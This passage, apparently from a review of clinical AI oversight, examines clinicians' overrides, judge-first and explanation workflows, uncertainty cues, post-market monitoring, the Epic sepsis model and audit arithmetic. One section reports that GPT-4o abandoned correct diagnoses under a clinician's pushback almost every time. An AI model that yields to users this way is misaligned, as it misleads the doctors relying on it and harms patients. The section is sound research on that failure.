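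These two studies suggest that AI may not work as a safeguard for tired doctors, because the doctors who most need its help may be the least likely to use it. A log of overrides would also miss this problem. A general practitioner who doesn't use the stethoscope has no recommendations to override, so the practice would look fully compliant.

### What a hospital has to record

Two radiologists can have the same override rate even if one corrects the AI's errors and the other adds new ones. The rate also depends on how accurate the AI is. In the example at the start of this section, the clinicians override 85 of 1,000 recommendations when the AI is 90% accurate and 120 when it is 80% accurate, although their habits haven't changed. A rising override rate might therefore mean that clinicians have become more stubborn, or that the AI has become less accurate and they have noticed.

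To judge the overrides, a hospital has to record what the AI recommended, what the clinician did instead and what the patient turned out to have. Recording only that the clinician overrode the AI isn't enough, because in 10 of the 40 AI errors that clinicians overrode in the example, their own answer was also wrong. A record of only "accept" or "reject" would also have been wrong for more than half of the Kenyan cases, in which the officer followed part of the advice. The hospital also needs to record whether the clinician opened the recommendation, and which software version and threshold were in use, since either can change how often the AI is right. A brief reason for the override would help distinguish doctors who acted on something they saw in the patient from doctors who disliked the tool, but requiring an explanation discourages overriding.

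To find out whether overrides improve on the AI's accuracy, the hospital only needs to look at the overrides. In the example, it would find 30 improvements, 45 new errors and 10 cases where the override made no difference, for a net loss of 15. The 60 errors that clinicians accepted don't affect this comparison, because the AI alone would have made them too. To find those missed errors, the hospital also has to check some accepted recommendations. A random sample of 150 of the 915 accepted recommendations would contain about ten of them.

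Even good records may not quickly show whether overrides help. If overrides did as much good as harm, chance alone would produce a split as uneven as 30 to 45 about one time in ten. A small department would need several years to collect enough cases, and by then it would probably have a different version of the software. It would also struggle to find out whether the radiologist or the software was right. When a radiologist overrides a warning and the patient doesn't have a biopsy, nobody learns what the biopsy would have shown, though the patient's next scan may answer the question a year later.

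The record should also include how serious each mistake was, because the totals don't show this. A hospital could reasonably accept a net loss of 15 right answers if the overrides had mainly caused extra scans and had prevented several missed cancers.

### What a doctor should do about a disagreement

Records show how a hospital's clinicians have done on average, but a doctor who disagrees with the AI about a particular patient still has to decide what to do. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma examine this problem through an invented case. A 75-year-old patient arrives in the emergency department with sudden breathlessness, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. A scan shows a small blood clot in one of the minor arteries of the lung. Blood thinners are the standard treatment for such clots, which can be fatal, but this patient has kidney disease and has bled from the gut before. The evidence on whether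 very small clots need treatment is mixed. A well-tested AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while an experienced doctor, Dr. Parker, would rather give none and watch the patient closely.

One proposal is that Parker should defer to the AI. Bjerring and Busch argue that a doctor who meets her epistemic obligations will align her verdict with that of a superior system, although they worry about how this affects patient-centred care. Grote and Berens think that if a dermatologist and an algorithm disagree with equal confidence, deferring to the algorithm would seem reasonable because it has probably learned from several experts.

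Pozzi and colleagues reply that accuracy doesn't make the AI an authority on the whole decision. The patient has told Parker about bad experiences with blood thinners, and Parker can see that the patient is stable. The system may lack both facts. They also say that claims about AI outperforming doctors are often inflated. That is harder to maintain for diagnosis since the study in *Science* in which MAI-DxO far outscored generalist physicians on simulated cases. Their point about missing information still holds, because a system that is better than doctors on average can lack information the patient has just given the doctor.

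By contrast, laws and professional guidelines lean towards overruling. Article 14 of the AI Act, the World Health Organization's guidance and the American Medical Association's principles all call for a human to be able to override the AI. Pozzi and colleagues complain that none of them explains when a clinician should do so. The rules let Parker reject the recommendation because she dislikes computers, just as they let her reject it because the patient is likely to bleed. The criticism is fair if the rules are meant as advice to doctors, though their main purpose is to make sure that overriding is possible.

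Kempt and Nagel propose a *rule of disagreement*, under which a second doctor should give an opinion if an autonomous diagnostic AI contradicts the doctor in charge. Pozzi and colleagues object that treatment for a clot in the lung can't wait long, and that the second doctor might recommend a third treatment. They also point out that the rule doesn't help when the doctor and the AI agree on a wrong answer.

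The rule looks better for diagnoses that can wait. In the example at the start of this section, there are 75 disagreements in which either the AI or the clinician is right. If a second doctor picked the right answer in 80% of these, the number of correct diagnoses would rise from 885 to 915, more than the AI gets alone. The hospital would need only 85 second opinions for every 1,000 cases. Any success rate above 60% would still beat the AI alone. That may be optimistic, since these are hard cases and the first clinician was right in only 40% of them.

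Pozzi and colleagues don't reject any of the three approaches outright, but they object that each treats a disagreement as a contest that one side has to win. Parker could instead repeat a test, look for further evidence or change her plan slightly. In their example, she reconsiders and chooses a short course of blood thinners, which is less than the AI recommended and more than she first intended.

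A compromise like this isn't automatically safer. If the clot is harmless, the short course exposes the patient to bleeding without benefit, and if it is dangerous, the short course may be too little. The cases in Kenya where clinicians partly followed the advice suggest that they can easily end up with a plan experts would not endorse. Pozzi and colleagues have a better argument when they ask what the disagreement is about. Parker and the AI may have different evidence, in which case she should check whether the missing facts would change the recommendation. They may agree on the evidence but weigh the risks differently, since both positions are cautious, one about the clot and the other about bleeding. Or they may differ over what matters to this patient, which more data about clots won't resolve.

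Because disagreements have such varied causes, Pozzi and colleagues advise against a standard protocol for all of them. That leaves the decision about how to proceed to a doctor who may be seven hours into a shift and worried about being sued for overriding a correct recommendation. A hospital could still set different defaults for different kinds of disagreement. If Ruth's radiologist and the software disagree about whether her nodule has grown, the radiologist should measure it again on the two scans they both used before overriding anything. If they disagree about whether she should have a biopsy, measuring again won't help, and her doctor should ask Ruth what she wants.

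## Can a different workflow protect independent judgement?

A doctor's disagreement with an AI is useful only if the doctor has a view of their own. The trial with AI-trained physicians in Pakistan suggested that training may not be enough to ensure this. Several research groups have therefore tested whether changing what clinicians see, and when, improves their decisions.

### Judging before or after the AI

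One remedy is to have clinicians record their own answer before they see the AI's. Ruth Hallam's radiologist would compare her two scans, record "9 mm, unchanged", and only then see the software's report that the nodule has grown. This should help because of *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A radiologist who has already written "unchanged" also has a reason to reopen the old scan. But a doctor who sees the AI's suggestions first may consider an illness they would otherwise have overlooked.

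In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared showing physicians an AI's analysis before and after they wrote their own answers. The 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. The 27 in the AI-first group pasted in each case and saw the AI's diagnoses and next steps before answering. The 43 in the AI-second group wrote their own answers using ordinary references such as PubMed, then pasted in the case along with those answers. The AI was supposed to analyse the case independently, then produce a table comparing its diagnoses with the physician's and criticising both. The physicians could then change their answers. Two doctors scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps, without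 knowing which group an answer came from.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary references | 75% |
| AI second | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both groups did better with the AI than physicians did without it. The 3-point difference between the groups could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect differences of about 10 points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

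The physicians' 75% score comes from the AI-second group's first answers, because no separate group worked without AI. Some of that group's improvement may come from a second look at the case. Everett and colleagues also didn't plant errors in the AI's advice. When an AI scores 87% and physicians score 75%, the order that leads physicians to adopt more of its answers will tend to look better, even if it makes them worse at noticing its mistakes. In the AI-second group, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after physicians saw the AI's advice and fell in 12.

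The trial also showed that physicians' answers influenced the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues checked how often the AI's list included all three diagnoses that a physician had first proposed. It did so in 3% of cases when the AI had seen only the case, but in 48% when it had also seen the physician's answers. For next steps, the figures were 24% and 52%. *From Tool to Teammate*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that the AI was instructed to do its own analysis "BEFORE making any consideration of the physician's input". A physician in the AI-second group could easily have mistaken this agreement for independent confirmation.

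How much a clinician's opinion sways the AI depends on the model. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 published cases, with no clinicians taking part. When they added the reasoning of an imaginary clinician who had missed the correct diagnosis, the models listed that diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often on average. GPT-4o's rate fell by almost 30 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's hardly changed. In three newer models, adding that the clinician wasn't confident reversed most or all of the drop.

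Lopez and colleagues also had the imaginary clinician argue with the models. GPT-4o switched every time when it was wrong and the clinician argued for the correct diagnosis, and 97% of the time when it was right and the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. A doctor therefore learns almost nothing from persuading such a model to agree. GPT-5 with extended reasoning gave up a correct diagnosis only 6–7% of the time, but it also accepted a valid correction only about a quarter of the time.

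Lopez and colleagues suggest getting an easily swayed model's answer before entering the clinician's reasoning. The clinician doesn't have to see that answer first. Ruth's hospital could run the software on her scans alone and hide the result until the radiologist has recorded a reading, so that neither influences the other. Keeping them separate is harder when the AI reads clinical notes, because a referral letter that says "probable pneumonia" already contains a doctor's opinion.

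Even then, committing to an answer first may not protect the clinician's judgement. In the heart-sound experiment, people who judged first did worse than the others once the AI had failed completely. A smaller study, *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026), found a similar tendency to follow the AI among physicians given 82 difficult hormone-related cases. Five junior specialists diagnosed each case alone and then reviewed the AI's answer, while three other junior specialists and three residents had the AI's answer from the start. Accuracy was similar, at 48–56% for the first group and 45–62% for the second. But the final diagnoses of those who judged first followed the AI's much more closely, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.88, against 0.29 to 0.75 in the other group.

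With so few physicians, the difference may reflect who was in each group. It is also possible that clinicians who compare their own answer with an AI's treat the AI's answer as the correct one. However, judging first also leaves a record of what the clinician thought without help, which a hospital can use to count disagreements and to find out whether its clinicians' unaided skills are declining.

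### Whether explanations expose errors or sell them

An explanation should let the clinician check the reasoning as well as the answer. If the software shows which two nodules it compared, Ruth's radiologist can see that they are different nodules. In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested a simpler kind of explanation with hospital clinicians, who diagnosed written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. Some clinicians saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, and some of them also saw which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the prediction. The biased predictions made their diagnoses worse, and the explanations didn't significantly reduce the harm.

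Language models can produce explanations in prose, which are easier to follow but may also be more persuasive. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which such explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained significant errors.

The format of the AI's output makes a large difference. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. One group saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation. Another saw five possible diagnoses ranked by likelihood, each with a short justification. A third saw one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

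| Output | AI's diagnosis correct | Gain over no AI, in percentage points (95% CI) | How often radiologists gave the AI's wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning rejected its wrong answers more often than those who saw the list, but about as often as those who saw a single diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that such reasoning helps physicians spot the AI's errors therefore holds only in comparison with the list. The reasoning group's advantage over the single-diagnosis group seems to come partly from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in one more case out of 20 when it reasoned step by step, and partly from following correct advice more often.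 The advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for how often each version was right. It disappeared when they looked only at cases that all the versions got right or all got wrong, though this also removed many of the cases in which the format could have mattered.

The result for the list is surprising, because the FDA had thought automation bias more likely with a single answer than with several. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so radiologists stop thinking of other possibilities. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4's first choice was wrong in seven of the 20 cases, and in three of those the correct diagnosis was further down the list. The study also counted any match with the AI as following it, so some radiologists may have reached the same wrong diagnosis by themselves.

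Clinicians can also use citations to check an AI's answer. In Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 46 physicians who treat skin disease each answered 16 questions. They then saw an AI's answer with passages from guidelines and a textbook, judged whether each passage supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

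In 48 of these decisions, the physician had started with the right answer and the AI gave a wrong one. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the passages supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. No passage could have shown that a wrong answer was right, so the physicians who saw support probably mistook text about the relevant disease or drug for proof of the AI's claim.

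The cause is less certain than it may appear from those figures. Chanda and colleagues didn't randomly assign convincing citations to answers, and physicians rated the passages after seeing the answer, so those whom the AI had already persuaded may have rated them generously. The citations were useful overall. By the physicians' majority judgement, the AI was right 93% of the time when a citation supported it and 66% of the time when none did. But the physicians still gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases, even though they had all judged first. A hospital that combines the two remedies shouldn't assume that it has solved the problem.

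### Friction, and evidence for both sides

*Friction* is any step added to make it harder to accept an output without thinking, such as a short wait before the answer appears or, when the clinician and the AI disagree, a reminder of who is responsible. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) reviews an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people got the AI's recommendation only on request or after a delay. This reduced overreliance on the AI, but their decisions were no better than those of people who saw a recommendation and explanation immediately. One likely reason is that friction also makes people slower to accept good advice.

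A more ambitious approach is to have the software present the case for two opposing diagnoses and let the clinician decide between them, as a judge does after hearing both sides. Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues developed this *judicial protocol* in Milan. Ruth's radiologist would see one argument that her nodule has grown and another that it hasn't. Since the software recommends neither, the radiologist has to look at the scans.

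*How to Explain in XAI?* (Fregosi, 2025) reports a first test with eight spine surgeons and eight radiologists. They looked at 18 X-rays of the spine and recorded whether each showed a fracture. Then they saw two coloured maps of the same image, one showing evidence for a fracture and one showing evidence against, and could change their answer. Their accuracy was no worse than before, and it improved among the more experienced clinicians. Worryingly, less experienced clinicians became slightly more confident without becoming significantly more accurate.

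The clinicians never saw an ordinary recommendation, so this doesn't show that two arguments are better than one recommendation. No one looked at the X-rays a second time without the maps either, and that might have helped as much. In *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza (2025) describe a study that compares two arguments with one recommendation, using clinicians and medical students, but they were still collecting data. Every participant does the five ordinary cases before the five judicial ones, so practice or tiredness could affect the result.

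The judicial protocol also has a built-in drawback. If the software is right 90% of the time, its preferred diagnosis is the most useful information it can give a clinician, and the protocol hides it. Instead, the clinician always gets a persuasive case for the wrong diagnosis. Fregosi herself expects a single recommendation to produce more accurate diagnoses. The protocol therefore makes most sense when the AI is not much better than the clinician, or when the choice depends on what the patient wants, as with Ruth's biopsy.

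The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a related idea, *evaluative AI*, in which people choose which possibilities to examine and the software supplies evidence for and against each. Kornowicz tested part of this idea with 375 members of the public in Germany, who estimated the probability that each of four people earned more than the median income. Some had no AI, others saw its estimate, its evidence, or both, and the rest could click to see the evidence for or against.

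The click-to-see group did worst and the group that saw only the AI's estimate did best, although the differences between the five groups were not statistically significant. Only 57 of the 91 people who could click looked at the evidence on both sides every time. Kornowicz also describes a study by Le and colleagues in which a similar design improved estimates of house prices without taking longer, so the idea may work in some settings. Neither task resembles diagnosis, where a doctor has specialist knowledge to test the evidence against and more reason to read it.

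### Showing the AI's uncertainty

Software can show clinicians which answers to doubt, instead of asking them to examine every answer equally carefully. This remedy has the most direct evidence from physicians. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi and colleagues asked 72 physicians with AI training to diagnose six written cases. All could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations contained a serious planted error in three cases. Half the physicians, chosen at random, also saw how accurate ChatGPT is on benchmark tests, along with a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The rating was an average of ratings from three language models of different families.

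Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the same team's earlier trial, putting errors in half the cases had lowered physicians' scores by about 14 points. If the trials are comparable, the cues recovered around half of that loss. The trial can't show how much of the gain came from the traffic light and how much from the general accuracy figure, though only the light could show physicians which of the six recommendations to distrust.

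The planted errors may have made the light look more useful than it would be in a hospital. Other language models should fairly easily spot an error that a researcher inserted into an otherwise good answer. They are more likely to share an error that ChatGPT makes by itself, and would then rate the answer highly.

Suppose an AI makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases and clinicians normally catch 30 of them. A warning light is then added, and it turns red for 70 of the errors. Clinicians are more alert when they see red, and they catch 42 of those 70. The light stays green for the other 30 errors, so clinicians relax and catch only 3, when they would have caught 9 without the light. The light raises the total caught from 30 to 45, but it leaves patients worse off in the cases where it misses the AI's error.

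Confidence scores have the same weakness. Scores are *well calibrated* if, for example, answers scored as 90% certain are right 90% of the time. Fregosi reports a study in which well-calibrated scores improved decisions, while misleading ones caused people to follow bad advice or reject good advice. A hospital would need to check calibration on its own patients and repeat the check as the software or the patients change, because a tool's accuracy may fall while its confidence scores stay just as high.

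Software could also withhold a doubtful answer, so that the clinician has nothing to defer to. Ma and colleagues, whose study Kornowicz summarises, showed people a recommendation only when the AI was more likely than they were to be right, and otherwise showed only an explanation. People thought more independently and over-relied on the AI less often. They were also estimating incomes. A hospital using this method would need to know how good each clinician is at each kind of case, which is another reason to record clinicians' judgements before they see the AI's.

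### The cost in time, and what happens after a month

Most of these procedures slow people down. Everett and colleagues' AI-second group took 688 seconds per case and the AI-first group 631, a difference that could be due to chance. Excluding the six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions widened the gap to 92 seconds, or about 15%. In Kornowicz's experiment, showing or offering evidence added 10 to 16 seconds to a task that took 41 seconds with a bare recommendation. For a radiologist who reads 100 scans a day, an extra 15 seconds per scan adds up to 25 minutes.

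Extra steps meant to protect independent judgement can weaken it if they leave clinicians short of time. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, found that time pressure moved people's judgements closer to the AI's. If a hospital adds a step to every scan without reducing the number of scans, radiologists may defer more to the AI on the later ones. It would be better to keep the slower procedures for decisions such as recommending a biopsy, where a mistake does more harm and an extra minute matters less.

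It is unknown whether any of these effects last. Everett and colleagues' sessions took an hour, Chanda and colleagues' took less, and Spitzer and colleagues call for longer studies. There is reason to expect some of the effects to fade. Even Kornowicz's participants opened the evidence more quickly after the first of their four tasks, and doctors in the emergency department described earlier used its AI system less each week. A radiologist who has to enter a reading before seeing the AI's may learn to type "no change" to get past the screen. Users may stop noticing a traffic light that is nearly always green.

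A hospital could detect the first of these habits by checking the readings that radiologists enter before seeing the AI's. If those readings become less accurate over six months, or take two seconds each, the procedure is no longer producing independent judgements.

Case-specific warnings have the best support so far from studies of clinicians' decisions, but that support comes from one trial with planted errors. Step-by-step reasoning made radiologists more accurate, but it didn't clearly help them reject wrong answers more than a diagnosis alone did. Trials with physicians don't show that judging a case before seeing the AI's advice protects them from bad advice, so the main reason to have them judge first is the record it leaves. The judicial protocol has had only a small test with clinicians, and the evidence for delays, evaluative AI and withheld answers still comes mainly from studies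 in which people estimated things like incomes and house prices.

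## Do checks after the fact catch harm in time?

Some wrong advice will get past a hospital's clinicians whatever procedure it uses, and somebody has to find out afterwards which patients it reached. Suppose Ruth Hallam has already had her needless biopsy. The hospital can make the next patient safer only if it has a record that the software reported growth and that the radiologist accepted the finding, and knows that the laboratory found no cancer. Someone must also connect these facts, look for other patients like Ruth, and either switch off the growth comparison or reach a person who can.

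### What a later check depends on

A signed report that reads "nodule, growing" doesn't show whether the software or the radiologist identified the growth first. *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity* (2026) warns that hospitals without settled oversight arrangements may also document software versions inconsistently, which makes it hard to tell which other patients to recall.

Outcomes often arrive late. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, give the example of a second cancer, which may take years to appear. They suggest monitoring an earlier outcome as a warning sign. If a model predicts whether patients will survive for 30 days, the hospital can check each week how well the model predicts five-day survival. This shortens the delay, but a model could keep predicting early deaths well while getting worse at predicting later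 ones.

Hospitals also have little to compare their outcomes with. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) reports a search for trials of every AI device that the FDA had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and 3 had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. A hospital that sees 4% of its patients readmitted after using a tool will rarely know whether it should have expected 3% or 5%.

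Even when somebody notices a problem, it may go uncorrected. *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity* describes how responsibility for monitoring can spread across departments until clinicians' complaints no longer reach anyone with the authority to change the tool. Someone with that authority may also hesitate to withdraw a tool based only on a suspicion.

Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose a milder response. They describe five levels of authority, from software that only supplies information to software that manages care and adapts as it goes. They want hospitals to withhold, downgrade or suspend an AI's actions when the conditions that justified its authority no longer hold. For example, software that books biopsies by itself could go back to drafting orders for a physician to approve. A hospital could make this change the day it installs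 a new scanner, before anyone is harmed. Liu and Liu don't claim to have shown that their scheme makes delegated actions safe.

### When a tool changes the results used to judge it

Some outcomes never become known, because doctors used the AI's advice to decide whom to test. Suppose 1,000 people have scans, 20 of them have cancer, and the software flags 60 people, including 15 of the 20. If doctors biopsy only the people it flagged, they find 15 cancers, and the hospital's records show that the software flagged every known case, although its true sensitivity is 75%. The five people it missed may come back with symptoms a year or two later, or go to another hospital. Following up a random sample of 100 of the 940 unflagged people would probably not reveal the problem, since more than half of such samples would include none of the five.

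Successful treatment can also hide the outcome a patient would have had without it. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) explain in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that a model can make its own predictions wrong by leading doctors to prevent the event it predicted. Suppose an alert flags 100 patients, 50 of whom would deteriorate without early treatment. Nurses treat all 100 early, and only 20 deteriorate. The alerts would appear to be right 20% of the time instead of 50%, and the hospital might abandon a tool that had helped prevent 30 patients from deteriorating.

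Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. When the tool raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, its sensitivity appeared about 40% lower than it really was, and the share of its alerts that were right appeared about 65% lower.

A hospital could avoid the distortion by hiding the tool's output for a random group of patients, but once staff rely on the tool, those patients may get worse care. It could instead track whether patients do better overall. If they don't, the cause may be the tool, staff ignoring it, or the lack of a good treatment for what it predicts. Ansari and colleagues propose estimating how many bad outcomes the extra treatment prevented and adding them back to the count of correct alerts. In the example, the tool lowered the rate of deterioration by 30 in 1,000, or 0.03, and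 flagged 0.10 of the patients. The corrected share of alerts that were right is 0.20 + 0.03/0.10 = 0.50.

This method recovered the true figures in simulations, but it hasn't been shown to work in a hospital. It requires a good estimate of how well the treatment works, and nobody can prove that such an estimate accounts for everything that influenced who got treated. It also covers only tools that make one prediction per patient, which rules out a sepsis model that recalculates its score every 15 minutes.

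Untested patients can make a tool look better than it is, while successful treatment makes it look worse. A hospital therefore can't correct its figures just by assuming they overstate the tool's performance.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a study of 38,455 hospital stays. They measured how often the model gave a patient who developed sepsis a higher score than one who didn't. Random scoring would do this half the time. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but the researchers found 63%.

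The Epic Sepsis Model set off alerts for nearly one patient in five, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. It still missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, traced the gap to how Epic had defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise, and when. The Michigan team excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Epic disputed the study, and Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was correct by its own definition. But Michigan's definition tests an alert better, because a warning is of little use to a doctor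 who has already ordered antibiotics.

The results appeared about three years after the model's release, but they came from hospital stays in 2018 and 2019, so the evidence had existed well before then. Other hospitals using the model presumably had similar records but lacked someone to analyse them. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) lists the case as an example of an "accountability vacuum", in which nobody has clear responsibility for validating, monitoring and correcting a clinical AI system.

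Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital could tune to its own patients. Each customer had to make the switch itself. By Epic's count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, but more than 100 organisations were still using the first, four years after the Michigan study.

The replacement is better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems:

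| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient with sepsis scored above one without | 65–84% | 82–92% |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis, at a threshold that catches 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The score threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another hospital's threshold could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

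This study also shows how hard it is to judge a tool already in use. Wong and colleagues counted patients as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and given antibiotics, so they missed anyone whose sepsis went untreated. The alerts may also have prompted some of those orders, which would make the alerts look more accurate. Sepsis rates stayed the same after the version changed, which makes a large distortion less likely. The researchers would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. They didn't measure whether the new version saved lives.

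### Twelve studies that describe no lasting oversight

It is unclear whether the Epic model's failure is unusual. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) reports a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. None described a formal mechanism for continuing oversight by clinicians, though nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing.

Yesil's conclusion that oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live" goes further than the finding. The report doesn't name the review or explain how its authors chose the 12 studies. Even if they had chosen at random, finding no mechanism for oversight after launch in 12 studies would be compatible with about a fifth of deployments having one. A paper about building and launching a tool may also leave out a committee that meets monthly after launch.

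Some hospitals and health services do check their AI tools. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* describes how an NHS trust, while introducing fracture-detection software, studied cases where clinicians and the software disagreed, and used what it learned to write a checklist for later projects. A former chief medical officer of an Australian virtual care service told Pulse+IT that a feedback loop based on clinicians' overrides of the service's AI triage was among its most valuable safeguards. She also said that organisations often validate a tool at the start and then move on.

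The American College of Radiology advises hospitals to monitor their AI tools, but there is little research on how to do it. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) describes the evidence on particular methods as sparse and heterogeneous.

### What the law requires once a tool is in use

In the United States, FDA rules give a manufacturer 30 days to report that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or that it malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to do so if it happened again. The manufacturer has five working days if it has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. A hospital has ten working days to report a death to the FDA and the manufacturer, or a serious injury to the manufacturer. It doesn't have to report a malfunction that has hurt nobody,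 so if Ruth's radiologist catches the false growth finding in time, the hospital can legally leave it unreported.

Manufacturers start most recalls voluntarily, and they must tell the FDA within ten working days when they correct or remove a device to reduce a risk to health. The FDA can order a recall if there is a reasonable probability that the device would cause serious harm or death.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to collect data on a device throughout its life. They must report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 10 if a patient died or had an unexpected serious decline in health, and within 2 if there is a serious threat to public health. They must also report a significant rise in less serious incidents, which could expose a fault that no single case would reveal. The Regulation requires member states to encourage hospitals to report incidents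 but leaves it to national law whether hospitals must do so.

The AI Act will require hospitals to monitor high-risk systems, inform the provider of serious incidents and keep automatic logs for at least six months. For most AI medical devices, these duties start in August 2028. Six months is short for a screening tool, because the MASAI researchers needed two years to count the cancers that screening had missed.

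All the incident deadlines start only when someone suspects that the device contributed to the incident. Ruth's doctors may record her collapsed lung as a complication of the biopsy and never consider the software. The device rules also do not cover software outside the legal definition of a device, however many patients it affects.

Regulation can also slow down repairs. In *Who moved my scan?*, Raz, Inbar and colleagues (2025) argue that the cost of having a changed system reassessed almost always leads companies to avoid retraining it once it is in use. The FDA now lets developers set out planned changes in advance, so they needn't seek a new approval for each one. This should help with changes the developer foresaw, but those may not include the fix for a fault like the mismatched nodules.

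### How many patients come to harm before an audit notices

Suppose an AI seriously harms 0.5% of the patients it makes decisions about, and a hospital audits a random 5% of cases. An audit of that size is realistic. *Beyond Time Saved* suggests that doctors who use AI to write their notes check one in 20 of them against a version they write themselves, and Utah's prescription pilot will eventually review 5–10% of renewals.

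The chance that *n* audited cases include no harmed patient is 0.995ⁿ. It falls to 5% at 598 cases, so the hospital needs to audit about 600 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmed patient. By then it has treated 12,000 patients, and about 60 of them have come to serious harm, including about three in the audit.

| Share of cases audited | Patients treated by the 600th audit | Patients seriously harmed |
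|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12,000 | 60 |
| 20% | 3,000 | 15 |
| 50% | 1,200 | 6 |
| 100% | 600 | 3 |

The audit could find a harm sooner. It has a 50% chance of finding the first one within about 140 audits, after 2,800 patients and 14 serious harms. But a single harm doesn't show that the tool caused it. If ordinary care causes the same harm in 0.2% of patients, 600 audits would have about a 70% chance of including at least one case even if the tool were no worse.

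The example also assumes that auditors recognise every harm in the cases they audit, and that harm is visible immediately. If they recognise only half, the hospital has to audit about twice as many cases, and about 120 patients come to harm. If the harm takes six months to appear and the hospital treats 100 patients a day, it treats another 18,000 patients in that time, and 90 of them come to harm.

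Auditing the patients most at risk helps more than auditing slightly more patients. Suppose half of the harm falls on a tenth of patients, such as those with transplants or several illnesses. The rate of harm in that group is 2.5%, and about 120 audits are enough to detect it. A hospital that audits 5% of its patients, all from this group, reaches 120 audits after treating 2,400 patients, by which time 12 harms have occurred. But the hospital has to know beforehand who is at risk, and it will learn nothing about its other patients.

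*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* would allow audits alone for some administrative tasks, but recommends stronger control beforehand for diagnosis and treatment. This is a reasonable starting point, but the kind of harm matters more than the kind of task. Audits alone are safe for software that sends appointment reminders if its worst error is a wasted afternoon. Software that cancels appointments needs checks beforehand, because one of the appointments may be for a biopsy. Renewing a prescription for hay fever tablets is treatment, but it could also be checked afterwards.

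Later audits come too late for sepsis alerts, since *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% rise in mortality. Decisions about blood thinners and lung biopsies are also poorly suited to later audits. The hospital can't undo a stroke, even if it can later compensate some of the 60 patients.

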